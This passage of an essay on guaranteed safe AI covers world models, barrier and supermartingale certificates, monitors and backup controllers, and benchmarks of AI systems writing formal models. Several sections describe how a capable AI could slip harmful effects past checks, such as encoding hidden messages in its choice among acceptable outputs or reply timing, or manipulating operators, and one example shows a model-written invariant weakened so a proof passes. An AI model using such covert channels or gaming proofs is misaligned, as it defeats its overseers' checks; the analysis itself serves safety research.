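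For systems that change continuously, such as the voltages in a grid, Capucci and Myers use Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl, which falls as the system settles and can rise only when something disturbs it. When one part's output disturbs another, it uses up some of this tendency to settle. Capucci and Myers call the amount used the slack, and the slacks add up as parts are joined. If each connection used up 30%, three would leave 10%, and a fourth would make the proof of stability fail, though the system might still be stable.

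*Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes a similarly abstract structure for software, in which verified programs connect through the same wiring as the programs themselves. Capucci and Myers's results cover both this kind of stability and claims that a system's state stays within bounds. Both papers are pure theory so far, and Capucci and Myers leave practical tools to later work.

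Even with good tools, the conditions would cover only the connections that somebody had included. The diagram omits the pipe from the rooftop tank, for example. Two pumping stations may each have a correct certificate but depend on the same power cable, and checking the water pipes between them won't reveal this. Each part may have a modeller who knows it thoroughly, while nobody is responsible for the connections between parts.

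### Accuracy without exactness

Dickson's main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof can only cover a simplified, approximate representation of the world. Ammann agrees that no model is perfect but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, that limit can be entirely correct even though nobody can predict the temperature at noon.

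I think she is right, and the three conditions for a sound model explain why. Simplification isn't a defect in itself. The tank model is extremely simplified, yet its proof carried over in full before there was any backflow. Approximation matters when it errs in the wrong direction, as when a model puts the maximum demand at 3 litres and the real maximum is 3.1.

Dickson also argues that a proof about the physical world would need detailed and complete data about initial conditions, which nobody can collect. Ammann answers that only a model that makes exact predictions needs such data. The tank example supports her answer. Suppose the gauge can be wrong by up to 2 litres in either direction, so the AI never knows the true volume. The AI can still follow the rule "add 3 litres if the gauge reads below 15, otherwise add nothing". When the gauge reads below 15, the inflow matches the greatest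 possible demand, so the volume cannot fall. When it reads 15 or more, the tank holds at least 13 litres and can safely lose 3. The rule works from any starting volume between 10 and 100 litres.

This reply is weaker when safety depends on a detail that nobody can bound. For example, the safety of a dose of penicillin depends on whether the patient is allergic. If the model leaves that open, a machine can rule out an allergic reaction only by never giving penicillin, which makes it useless to a patient who needs the drug for pneumonia. Someone has to find out about the allergy, since that can't be worked out with a more tolerant kind of mathematics.

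Dickson's example of what verification achieves today is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers could guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but the guarantee didn't cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the lander's computer. Ammann concedes that the systems people can now verify are simpler than the ones she has in mind, and that verifying them takes a great deal of labour. She cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained entirely in simulation, as evidence that a partial model of a messy physical process can be good enough. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to win matches against people.

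The robot is an odd example for Ammann's purpose because, as she says, the springs have no certified error bound. It shows that a rough model can be useful, but a guarantee needs a sound model, and the robot loses only a point if its guess about the rubber is bad. Ammann would rely on a runtime monitor to detect when the data departed from such an approximation. That is sensible engineering, but it makes the guarantee depend partly on the monitor instead of the proof.

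Dalrymple and colleagues have another answer to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If such an AI is possible, they reason, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a defender needs a more complete model than an attacker does, just as a householder needs to know about every unlocked window and a burglar needs to know about only one. An AI could have an excellent model of the few events its plan depends on, and people still couldn't use that model to show that nothing else can go wrong. The argument also gives no reason to think that people could read the AI's model.

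In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only replaces the safety problem with the problem of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what might go wrong and asking directly why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

He is right that the problem moves, but moving it can be worthwhile. Before the proof, the tank's owner had to worry about every sequence of demands and every decision an opaque AI might make. Afterwards, the owner has to confirm that customers draw between 0 and 3 litres, that the requested inflow arrives and that no other water enters or leaves, all of which a plumber can check in an afternoon. Threat modelling would raise the same questions, and a good session might well have found the rooftop tank, but it wouldn't show, as the proof does, that the controller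 can handle every combination of threats. For the DNA case in its original form, moving the problem achieves little, because confirming the model would be about as hard as the original problem.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds goes further and calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations are feasible without being vacuous (so permissive that nothing useful follows from them). This is too strong as a general statement, because the tank has a useful sound over-approximation, and so do some engineered systems whose operating conditions people control. The criticism is fair for the more ambitious applications, for which neither Ammann nor the 2024 paper provides a finished example. Someone would have to try modeling a power grid to find out whether it is more like the tank or the DNA.

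### Can a model of human psychology be sound and useful?

Ammann says that guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly, partly because they could model and exploit human psychology. One commenter asks her to sketch a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that would stop an AI from exploiting it. This is a good challenge because she uses that danger to define the method's purpose.

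Another commenter constructs an answer from Ammann's remarks about hidden messages. She suggests requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it can convey one bit of information per use. She also assumes that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than some number *N* of bits, and adds a rule that people use the AI no more than *N* times.

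This has the right form for a proof, but most useful questions have more than one acceptable answer, so the designers would have to add a rule for choosing among them and then prove that the AI had followed it. The bits also accumulate, so over twenty uses the AI can choose among more than a million sequences of answers and refusals. And as the commenter points out, information can leak by other routes, such as how long the AI takes to reply. If an observer can tell which second of a minute the reply arrived in, the timing alone can carry almost six bits.

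The main difficulty is choosing *N*. The commenter admits that nobody knows a good value, and thinks it would differ between a minute and a year. The model isn't sound if *N* is too high, and if *N* is zero, the model is sound but nobody may use the AI. The pipe model can rely on hydraulics, but there is no comparable theory of persuasion. Experiments can show that a certain message failed to manipulate certain people, but not that every message of that length would fail with everyone.

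So the challenge still applies, at least to an AI that talks to people. A designer can sometimes avoid it by limiting what a person can do after the conversation. If the tank's operator can change the inflow only within the safe range, the volume stays between 10 and 100 litres whatever the AI has persuaded the operator to do. This protects the water supply, but the AI could still persuade the operator to give away their savings.

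## How a model is used to check an AI system's actions

A program that limits the tank's operator to safe inflows checks each action against the model before it takes effect. A verifier can also check a whole control policy, the rule a controller uses to choose its action in every state, before anyone deploys it. It can also check a program or plan that an AI has written. These checks differ in how much computation they need and how much of the AI they have to analyse.

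### Actions, policies and plans

To check an action, a gatekeeper uses the model to work out every state that could come next, and accepts the action only if all of them are acceptable. If the tank holds 12 litres and the AI proposes no inflow, customers could draw it down to 9 litres, which is too low, so the gatekeeper rejects the proposal and adds at least 1 litre. This check takes a few sums. It works for any AI because the gatekeeper doesn't examine how the AI reached its proposal.

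The hard part is knowing which states are acceptable. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second towards a wall 24 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres a second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop, so it can no longer avoid the wall. A gatekeeper that only checked the next state for collisions would detect the problem too late. It needs the set of states from which the car can still avoid the wall, and somebody has to compute that set beforehand.

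Checking a whole policy means proving in advance that the action it chooses is safe in every state the system can reach. The controller can then run without a gatekeeper, which helps when it has only a millisecond to act. But if the policy is a neural network, the proof has to cover the network's output in infinitely many states.

A program or plan is easier to examine because it stays fixed while the verifier works on it, and the size of the AI that wrote it doesn't matter. According to Ammann, ARIA's intended applications include planning tools whose recommendations come with guarantees that people can check against a formal model.

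A plan that responds to the tank's volume can stay safe for much longer than one fixed in advance. Suppose the AI writes a fixed list of inflows, one for each minute. Total demand over *n* minutes can be anything from 0 to 3*n* litres, so the range of possible volumes widens by 3 litres a minute. After 30 minutes the range fills the whole 90-litre band between the limits, so no fixed list is safe for longer than that. A one-line program that reads the gauge and adds 3 litres whenever the volume is below 13 is safe indefinitely.

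### Barrier functions

A barrier function is a certificate that a system can stay out of unsafe states. It assigns every state a number *B*, which must be negative in every unsafe state. Wherever *B* is zero or more, the controller must have an action available that keeps *B* from falling below zero. A system that starts with *B* ≥ 0 stays safe as long as the controller chooses such actions.

For a car at distance *d* from the wall, with speed *s* and maximum braking *a*, a suitable function is

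*B* = *d* − *s*²/(2*a*),

the distance left over if the driver brakes fully from now on. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so *B* stays constant. If it was zero or more when the braking began, the car stops in time.

Engineers usually limit how fast *B* may fall, so that the controller has more freedom far from danger than close to it. The condition in Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, is that some available action must satisfy

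d*B*/d*t* ≥ −α(*B*),

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Suppose *B* may fall each second by at most its present value. At 20 metres a second, the car may hold its speed until it is 45 metres from the wall, where *B* is 20. At 30 metres it must brake at 6 metres a second per second or more, and at 25 metres only full braking will do. A gatekeeper can apply this test to each command from the AI with a line of arithmetic.

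The certificate is reliable only if the figure for the brakes is accurate. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, and it would need 100 metres to stop.

### Bounding the chance of danger

Some systems face random disturbances that could, with a tiny probability, push them into danger whatever the controller does. For these, a verifier can at best bound the probability. One certificate for this purpose is a supermartingale, a score that never rises on average. Suppose the score meets these conditions:

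- it is never negative;
- it is 1 or less in every starting state;
- it is at least 100 in every unsafe state;
- from any other state, its average value one step later is no higher than its present value.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1%. To see why, let *p* be the probability of reaching one within *n* steps, and freeze each run's score when the run first reaches an unsafe state. The frozen score still never rises on average, so its average after *n* steps is at most 1. A fraction *p* of the runs have a score of at least 100, and the rest have at least 0, so the average is also at least 100*p*. Therefore *p* is at most 1%. This holds for every *n*, so the bound applies however long the system runs.

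The bound can't be improved without further information about the system. For example, a gambler might start with £1 and bet £1 at a time on a fair coin until he has either £100 or nothing. His money meets all four conditions, with £100 as the "unsafe" state, and his chance of reaching £100 is exactly 1%, which equals the bound.

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) trained neural networks to compute a stricter kind of score, which must fall by some minimum amount on average at each step until the system reaches its goal. Such a score shows that the system reaches its goal as well as that it stays safe. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) obtained a tighter bound on the probability of failure by using the fact that a system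 moves only so far in one step. In the paper's example, the score falls by an average of 1% at each step and would need about 200 steps to climb from 1 to 100, which cuts the bound from 1% to about 0.13%.

Higher probabilities of safety are harder to verify. A guarantee of 99.9999% requires a score of at least a million in unsafe states, so the score has to rise very steeply between the starting states and the unsafe ones. The verifier checks a grid of states and uses a limit on the steepness to cover the states in between, so a steeper score needs a finer grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) trained the network on the logarithm of the score, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. With this change and better estimates of steepness, they verified neural network policies at probabilities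 as high as 99.9999%.

That figure depends on the probabilities in the model. If a modeller can give only a set of possible distributions for the wind, the score must not rise on average under any of them. Few people could claim that the chance that the model itself is wrong is below one in a million.

For many systems, the verifier also cannot give a bound that holds for all time. If a pumping station has at least a one-in-a-million chance of flooding every minute, whatever its state, it will almost certainly flood eventually. The verifier can instead let the score rise by up to *c* per step on average, which bounds the chance of flooding within *n* steps at (1 + *cn*)/100. If *c* is 0.001 and a step takes a minute, the bound is 2.4% after a day and reaches 100% after about ten weeks.

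### Training a network to be the certificate

The car's barrier function follows from school physics. For many nonlinear systems nobody can write one down, so researchers train a neural network to compute it. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual loop:

1. A learner trains the network to meet the certificate's conditions at a sample of states.
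2. A verifier, using the full model, searches the entire state space for a violation.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to the training data and resumes training.
4. If it proves that no violation exists, the network is a valid certificate.

Users don't have to trust the learner, because a badly trained network fails the verifier's check. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier as unintuitive, but reports that it works surprisingly well on many different problems. The loop between learner and verifier can run out of time on a safe system, so a failure doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

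An early large test, reported in *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), used 194 verification tasks from ten standard hardware circuit designs. One design was a buffer that must fill completely and empty completely, again and again for ever. The certificate was a number, computed by tiny neural networks with hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons, that had to keep falling for as long as a run was violating the specification. The number couldn't fall for ever, so the violation had to end. With up to five hours per task, the method solved 180 tasks, against 156 for the better of two commercial tools and 117 for the better of two academic ones. It failed on all ten tasks from one design, a video controller, because training got stuck.

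The verifier's counterexamples played little part in this result, because the random training runs covered the circuits so well that only four tasks needed retraining. Checking the certificate was easier than solving the original problem, but checking the network still took longer than training it on 97% of the tasks. Hardware is also a favourable case because the manufacturer builds the chip from the same design file that the verifier analyses, so the model is unusually close to the physical chip.

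Physical systems with continuous motion are harder to check. Vertovec and colleagues worked on the verifier's part of the loop. Their program divides the state space into small regions and replaces the network's curved output in each one with straight upper and lower bounds. If the bounds prove that the conditions hold or fail, the program moves on to the next region. Otherwise, it cuts the region in two and repeats the check. The table compares the program with dReal, an established solver, on six test problems.

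| Neurons in each hidden layer | Vertovec and colleagues | dReal | Regions examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 seconds | 635 seconds | 1,432 |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 seconds | 1,820 seconds | 3,554 |
| 64, 64 | 25 seconds | Timed out | 25,446 |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 seconds | Timed out | 9,142 |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 seconds | Not applicable | 4,608 |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 seconds | Not applicable | 3,026,098 |

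This is a large improvement, and Vertovec and colleagues achieved it on an old desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. But networks of the same size took from under two seconds to 36 minutes, depending on the problem. The number of state variables is a particular concern because, as with the twenty tanks, each added variable multiplies the number of states to cover, and a national power grid has many thousands of variables. This program divides the space adaptively, which delays the problem but does not remove it.

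Other recent work has similar limits. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) studies networks whose output consists of flat pieces, and finds that listing the pieces accounts for most of the running time. In the experiments of *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, a simple network was fast and reliable on a linear system, had moderate success on a polynomial one and failed on a non-polynomial one.

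All these methods start from a given model. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) instead derives the model from a single recorded run of the system. The run must be varied enough to reveal the dynamics, and someone has to justify the belief that it was. The method found certificates where the conventional conditions failed, but the loop still scales poorly.

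Dividing a task into stages can make verification easier. In an experiment by Žikelić and colleagues, an agent had to cross a square of nine rooms without touching the walls, while random noise disturbed its movements. The learner couldn't produce a verifiable policy for the whole journey. When the program split the journey into stages, with up to four hours for each, it found three verified policies that together led to the goal. But the lower bounds on the probability of success for individual stages included 75.1%, 72.3% and 57.7%. These bounds multiply, so three stages at 75% would guarantee only a 42% chance of completing the journey. A hospital or railway would need a much stronger guarantee, and this problem had only two state variables.

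### Monitors and backup controllers

Because of these limits, many designs leave the AI controller unverified and put verified parts around it. If a simpler backup controller takes over after a failed check, as in the gatekeeper plan, engineers call the design a Simplex architecture. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the Simplex architecture the last layer of defence for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models.

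*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a variant called black-box simplex. The advanced controller only has to keep the system in a state from which the backup controller can still keep it safe, so it doesn't have to be safe in the long run itself.

Suppose the car's backup controller applies the brakes fully, and a program checks the AI's commands once a second. The AI's commands would hold the car at 20 metres a second. At 50 metres from the wall, another second at that speed would leave 30 metres, and the car needs 25 to stop, so the AI may continue. At 30 metres, another second would leave only 10, so the backup controller takes over at once and the car stops 5 metres short of the wall. Ammann's version checks at least two steps ahead, which leaves a step for switching to the backup controller.

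Every action the AI is allowed to take leaves the car in a recoverable state, so the car stays safe as long as the model is accurate, even though the program checks only a moment ahead. But someone still has to prove that the backup works from every state in the recoverable set. Braking is an easy backup because a stationary car is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and a hospital can't suspend its supply of insulin. For such systems, designing the backup may take most of the effort. A very cautious backup also makes the recoverable set small, so the backup takes over often and the operator benefits less from the AI.

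The recoverability check relies on the model, so the system also needs a runtime monitor to detect when the model is wrong. If the tank's gauge drops 4 litres in a minute, for instance, the backup should take over. With a probabilistic model, the monitor needs a threshold for how unlikely events must be before it raises an alarm. A pump with a 1% chance of failing each minute, independently, will fail at least twice in about 12% of hours. An alarm set to go off at two failures an hour would sound nearly three times a day even if the model were perfect. Requiring more failures would reduce false alarms but delay detection of a pump that really was deteriorating.

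A monitor can also miss an error altogether:

- **The data may not reveal it.** Ice on the road changes nothing that the car's sensors record while it holds a steady speed. The error in the braking figure appears only when the backup controller brakes, which is when the car most needs the figure to be right. Regular tests of the backup would help.
- **The observations may be wrong.** If a camera network fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor receives a description of an empty road, which the model allows. Zheng and colleagues want perception software to pass on its evidence and uncertainty, and to report "unknown" when conditions are outside its range. That helps with blurred images, but less with a network that is confidently mistaken.
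- **The warning may come too late.** A monitor that detects a chemical leak has shown that the model was wrong, but the chemical is already in the river.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* gives an example of a problem that is better caught before the robot acts. A warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor finds a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never observed the forklifts there. In the paper's proposal, the verifier would mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. A monitor might detect a forklift only when the robot was already in front of it.

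### Large networks, short horizons and hidden effects

Hatfield-Dodds objects that nobody can verify the weights of a large AI model, which is true of present methods. The largest network that Vertovec and colleagues verified has about 66,000 weights, whereas large language models have billions. Zheng and colleagues also report severe difficulties in applying formal verification directly to such models and recommend checking the interfaces and outputs instead.

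The objection therefore rules out a proof about the whole policy when the policy is a large model. A gatekeeper or black-box simplex doesn't need such a proof, but it works only where a program can predict an output's effects. A program can predict the effects of an inflow, but to predict those of a paragraph of medical advice, it would need a model of the patient and of what the patient will do after reading it.

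Another objection, from Dickson's essay, is that guarantees will cover only short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a short guarantee is still useful if operators renew it. Before each guarantee expires, the verifier checks the controller again using the latest state. If the check fails, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. A shorter period makes each check easier but leaves the verifier less time to finish it.

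For this to work, each period must end in a state from which the system can still reach the safe mode. Otherwise the controller could meet its guarantee for the whole period and make a disaster unavoidable soon afterwards. The harm can also take months to appear. A controller could keep a reservoir within its legal limits every day in spring and still leave a town short of water in August. To prevent that, the recoverable set must exclude water levels too low for the summer. Someone has to work out those levels with a model that covers months before the controller can rely on the short check.

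The surroundings may also change between renewals. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) considers a new obstacle that appears after deployment. The method repairs the certificate near the obstacle, instead of retraining the policy and its certificate for the whole space, and checks that the system can switch safely between the old and new parts. This makes renewal more practical if somebody has noticed the obstacle and added it to the model.

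This mostly answers the objection when a reliable backup exists. Without one, a guarantee that expires in an hour is of little use to someone who needs the system to run all night.

A capable AI could still hide harmful effects in an output that passes the check. If many outputs would pass, the AI can choose among them for reasons that nobody examines. For example, an AI that chooses one of six inflows every minute can encode up to about 3,700 bits a day, enough for a message of about 460 characters. The tank would stay within its limits, but someone who reads the pump's log could receive the message.

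When it is too hard to prove that an answer is unique, Ammann would instead limit the entropy of the AI's choice, which measures how much information the choice can carry. If the AI may pick from 1,024 equally acceptable schedules, it can convey at most 10 bits. A trusted program could narrow the choice further by accepting only the cheapest schedule and breaking ties by a fixed rule, but someone would then have to prove that no cheaper schedule exists.

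These measures are practical for a pumping schedule but much less so for software, because a long program has an enormous number of correct versions. Restricting what the program can do is more useful. A program that sorts a hospital's delivery list might also send the list to a stranger and still meet a specification that covers only sorting. Running it on a computer with no network connection would prevent that leak, whichever version the AI had written.

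## Tests of AI systems that write formal models

Gatekeepers, barrier functions and backup controllers all depend on a model that somebody has already written. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups had AI systems write such models and measured the results. The results are hard to measure because a model can follow every rule of its language, run without errors and still describe the wrong system.

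In some experiments, the AI writes the model from a program's source code or a written description. In others, it can only act in an unfamiliar environment and watch what happens.

### From source code

Source code gives an AI system a lot to work from, because it determines what the program does. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI systems can model eleven pieces of real software in TLA+. The simplest is a lock of about 200 lines, which stops two parts of an operating system from changing the same data at once. The longest is the 5,360 lines of code that ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of computers, uses to elect a leader. Modeling a large system like this takes an expert months or years.

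A draft has four hurdles to clear, each with an automatic score:

1. It must parse, which means that it follows the grammar of TLA+.
2. It must run. A model checker explores its states, and the score is the share of the model's actions that occur without an error.
3. It must conform to recorded behaviour. The researchers log real runs of the program, and the score is the share of the program's actions that the model reproduces without a mismatch.
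4. It must satisfy the right invariants, which are properties that every run should have. For the lock, one invariant is that no two users ever hold it at once.

The 2025 paper tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and counted the best of five attempts. In May 2026, the same project reported a new round of tests on eleven AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, in *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*, published by SIGOPS, a professional society for operating-systems researchers. The table first gives Claude Sonnet 4's scores on the lock and on Etcd, a database that keeps identical copies of its data on several computers, then the 2026 results.

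| Hurdle | Lock, Claude Sonnet 4 | Etcd, Claude Sonnet 4 | Eleven AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 100% | 100% | Mostly near 100% |
| Runs | 100% | 25% | 30% to 92% |
| Conforms | 100% | 7.7% | About 46% on average |
| Satisfies invariants | 100% | 69.2% | About 41% on average |

When working directly from the code, none of the other three AI models tested in 2025 produced a draft formal model of Etcd that parsed. By 2026, AI models had little trouble with parsing, but their scores fell when the formal model had to behave like one particular program.

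The Etcd column also shows why checking the invariants isn't enough. Claude's draft satisfied more than two thirds of them while reproducing under a tenth of the program's actions. Only a quarter of the draft's own actions occurred when the model checker explored it, and a model in which little happens has few chances to violate an invariant. Across all the programs, the drafts violated 8.3% of the safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, but 41.9% of the liveness properties, which say that something good eventually does. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning about time. Inactive models may also be part of the explanation, because a model in which no process can acquire a lock never lets two processes hold it at once, but also never grants it to a process that is waiting.

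Some drafts were wrong because the AI had modelled a published description of an algorithm instead of the system's actual code. When the team first asked Claude for a model of Etcd, it produced a polished one that had very little to do with Etcd's own code. The model closely resembled the appendix of the research paper on Raft, the method Etcd uses to keep copies of its data identical.

Claude Sonnet's draft of the ZooKeeper election had subtler errors of this kind. Each ZooKeeper server stores only the latest vote from every other server, but the draft added each new vote to a set without removing the old one. If three votes out of five win and one server switches its vote from A to C, the draft could count that server for both and give A and C three votes each.

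The same draft mishandled the election's round number. When a real server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it moves up to round 2 and then processes the message. In the draft, a server could process only messages from its own round or earlier, so this step could never happen.

Because of these two errors, the draft allowed a wrong step in place of the real one, or no step at all, so a proof about the draft would not cover the actual election. An error that only made the model too cautious would have been harmless.

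### Conformance checking in practice

According to SIGOPS, the project now finds such errors by having a program cut each log into short windows. Each window contains the state before an action, the action and the state after it. The model checker then determines whether the model's version of the action can lead from the first state to the second. Because the checker tests every window separately, an error in one doesn't stop it from finding errors in later ones, and the tests give a pass rate for each action.

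This tests the central condition for a sound model, that every step of the real system has a counterpart in the model, but only on a sample of real steps. In one run, an action of a more complicated lock had no windows because the recorded program had never used that code. The logs may also leave out part of the state. If a database's log records only the length of a list and its last entry, the checker can't check whether the model handles the middle entries correctly.

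A model can also match every window by allowing anything to happen at any moment, but it would fail the invariants. A model in which nothing happens would keep many invariants but match almost no windows, so neither score means much alone.

The checking relies partly on AI. A language model pairs the names in a draft with those in the program's logs, because they rarely match, and translates the standard invariants into the draft's vocabulary. To test these steps, Cheng and colleagues made ten variants of correct models of Etcd and the lock by changing the names and the level of detail. All ten scored perfectly, so faulty matching is unlikely to explain the low scores.

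Even flawed drafts were useful because they reproduced known bugs in five of the systems. A model can be less accurate when it is used to find bugs than when it is used to prove there are none, because a programmer can check any rule-breaking run against the real code and discard it if the model is wrong. If the model produces no such run, the programmer has nothing comparable to check.

The low averages are for language models given little help, and more elaborate systems do better. In 2025, a tool that first translated the code statement by statement raised Claude Sonnet 4's conformance on Etcd from 7.7% to 15.4%. SIGOPS reports that Specula, an AI agent the benchmark's team is developing specifically for TLA+, now gets full scores for conformance and invariants on the current tasks. Because the same team built both, an independent test on unfamiliar programs would be more convincing. If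 the claim is correct, AI can already write models of programs a few thousand lines long that match every recorded step, at least where it can read the code and run the checks itself.

### From written descriptions

Some systems, such as hospital wards, have no source code, so a modeller has to start from documents and conversation. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 103 written descriptions of planning problems. The AI had to express each one in PDDL, a language for specifying which actions are available, when each is possible and what effects it has. For example, a warehouse robot can lift a box if it is next to the box and its gripper is empty, and afterwards it is holding the box.

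In their system, one AI agent searches the web for details missing from the description, and a second writes the model. A third then writes small tests of individual actions, and a fourth tries to carry out tasks inside the model, which can reveal that a goal is unreachable or that two facts contradict each other. The second agent uses the results to revise the model.

With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, this loop raised the share of valid models from 45.5% for a single attempt to 93.1%. Correctness rose from 38.5% to 75.4% on a measure that compares the draft with a reference model and penalises missing and extra elements. Scores were lowest for the conditions (63.7%) and effects (68.2%) of actions, which determine what can happen. The measure somewhat understates correctness, since a draft can differ from the reference and still be right.

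One weakness is that the same language model wrote the drafts and the tests. If it misreads 3 litres a minute as 3 litres an hour, it may put the same error in both the draft and the test, and the draft will pass.

Hu and colleagues also collected 1,526 sequences of drafts that ended in a model their testers accepted, and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller language model. Within the loop, training raised its share of valid models from 27.7% to 44.6%, but its correctness only from 21.8% to 28.2%, so it improved more at writing models that run than at writing correct ones. GPT-4.1-mini is also a small model, so these scores are a poor guide to what the strongest current systems can do.

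*Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, March 2026) used stronger ones. It generated simulators of seven systems, including an epidemic, a barbershop, a bank, a railway and a military airlift. DEVS is a standard way of building a discrete-event model from components that communicate only through declared connections. In a model of a warehouse, the components might be the robots, the chargers and the queue of orders.

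Their program first has the AI plan the components and the messages that pass between them. The AI then writes each component separately, so it never has to consider the whole system at once, and finally writes the code that joins them. GLM-4.7, one of the four language models tested, scored 0.74 out of 1 for behaviour with this approach, compared with 0.57 when it wrote an ordinary program and 0.30 when it wrote a whole DEVS model in one go.

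The table shows the main results for the planned approach. A simulator "runs" if it finishes without errors and writes its log in the right format. Its behaviour score is the share of rules that the log satisfies, or zero if the simulator doesn't run. A rule can cover one component, such as how long a haircut may take, or several, such as the requirement that no effect comes before its cause.

| AI model | Runs | Behaves correctly |
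|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Llama-4-17B | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Llama-4's simulators always ran, but they broke more than two thirds of the rules. It was the worst of the four models, yet a test that checked only whether the simulators ran would have ranked it first. About three quarters of the marks GPT-5.2 lost were for simulators that didn't run, which is a much less dangerous failure because everybody notices it.

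Chen and colleagues compared their approach with coding agents that can run a draft and use the feedback to correct it. With the OpenHands agent, feedback raised GLM-4.7's behaviour score from 0.75 to 0.91. It made no real difference to GPT-5.2, which scored 0.91 without it and 0.90 with it, and Llama-4's score fell from 0.22 to 0.12. Feedback helps only if the model can work out what caused the error. The scores are averages over seven scenarios with a wide spread, so small differences mean little.

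The descriptions were also unusually complete. Chen and colleagues described the behavior of existing simulators in 500 to 1,000 words each and derived the rules from the same source. They did this to test the writing of models separately from finding out what people want. A real warehouse manager's description would leave out much more.

### Repairing a model with failed proofs

A proof covers every run of a model, so a failed proof can point to errors that testing misses. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses failed proofs to correct models written in Event-B, a language for building models in stages.

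In this system, GPT-5 divides the written requirements among the stages and writes a model for the first one. A model checker then searches a limited range of cases for a run that breaks an invariant, and GPT-5 uses any counterexample to correct the model. Next, the Event-B software generates proof obligations, which are small theorems that, once proved, together show the model is consistent and keeps its invariants. A typical one states that if the tank's volume is within its limits before an action, it is still within them afterwards.

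Automatic provers handle most of the proof obligations. When a proof fails, the model may be wrong, or the prover may only need a hint. A program compares the failed proof with seven known patterns and suggests a remedy, and GPT-5 then chooses from a fixed set of small edits to the model, the proof or both. The system accepts the edits only if the obligation is then proved, and it reruns the earlier proofs whenever the model changes. After each stage, it moves on to a more detailed model and must prove that this model still conforms to the coarser one.

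On 27 systems with an average of 182 obligations each, it proved 97.9% of the obligations and met 93.8% of the written requirements. GPT-5 with automatic provers alone scored 89.2% and 69.0%, and PAT-Agent, an earlier system that relies on model checking, scored 95.6% and 75.8%. A complete model took 74 minutes on average. All the methods used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which is older than the AI models in the game experiments below.

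The figure for requirements is less reliable than the one for proofs because it depends on GPT-5's labels for which requirement each formula is supposed to express. It also depends on the detailed models preserving everything proved about the coarser ones, but in the nine most complex systems, the agent proved only 82% of the obligations that establish this.

A repair that Wang and colleagues present as a success shows how a formula can stop matching its requirement. The task was to model a search for the smallest number in a list. One requirement was that the search must end at a position in the list, and that the number there must be the smallest. GPT-5's first invariant was that whenever the search has a result, the number at that position is the smallest. The proof failed because the position might lie outside the list, where there is no number. The repaired invariant covers only results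 that are positions in the list, so it would hold even if the search ended outside the list.

That change lets the proof succeed, but it weakens the invariant. A search that ended at position 50 in a list of ten numbers would now satisfy it, although the requirement rules this out. The finished model avoids the error because a separate condition allows the search to end only at a position in the list. But a reader would be wrong to assume that the invariant expresses the requirement. The invariant should have required that whenever the search has a result, the result is a position in the list and the number there is the smallest.

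Some of the suggested remedies add an axiom, a statement that the provers accept without proof. In a world model, an axiom is an assumption about the world. For example, suppose a proof fails because the pump might deliver less water than the AI requests. Adding an axiom that the pump always delivers the full amount will make the proof succeed, even if the real pump sometimes delivers less.

### From interaction

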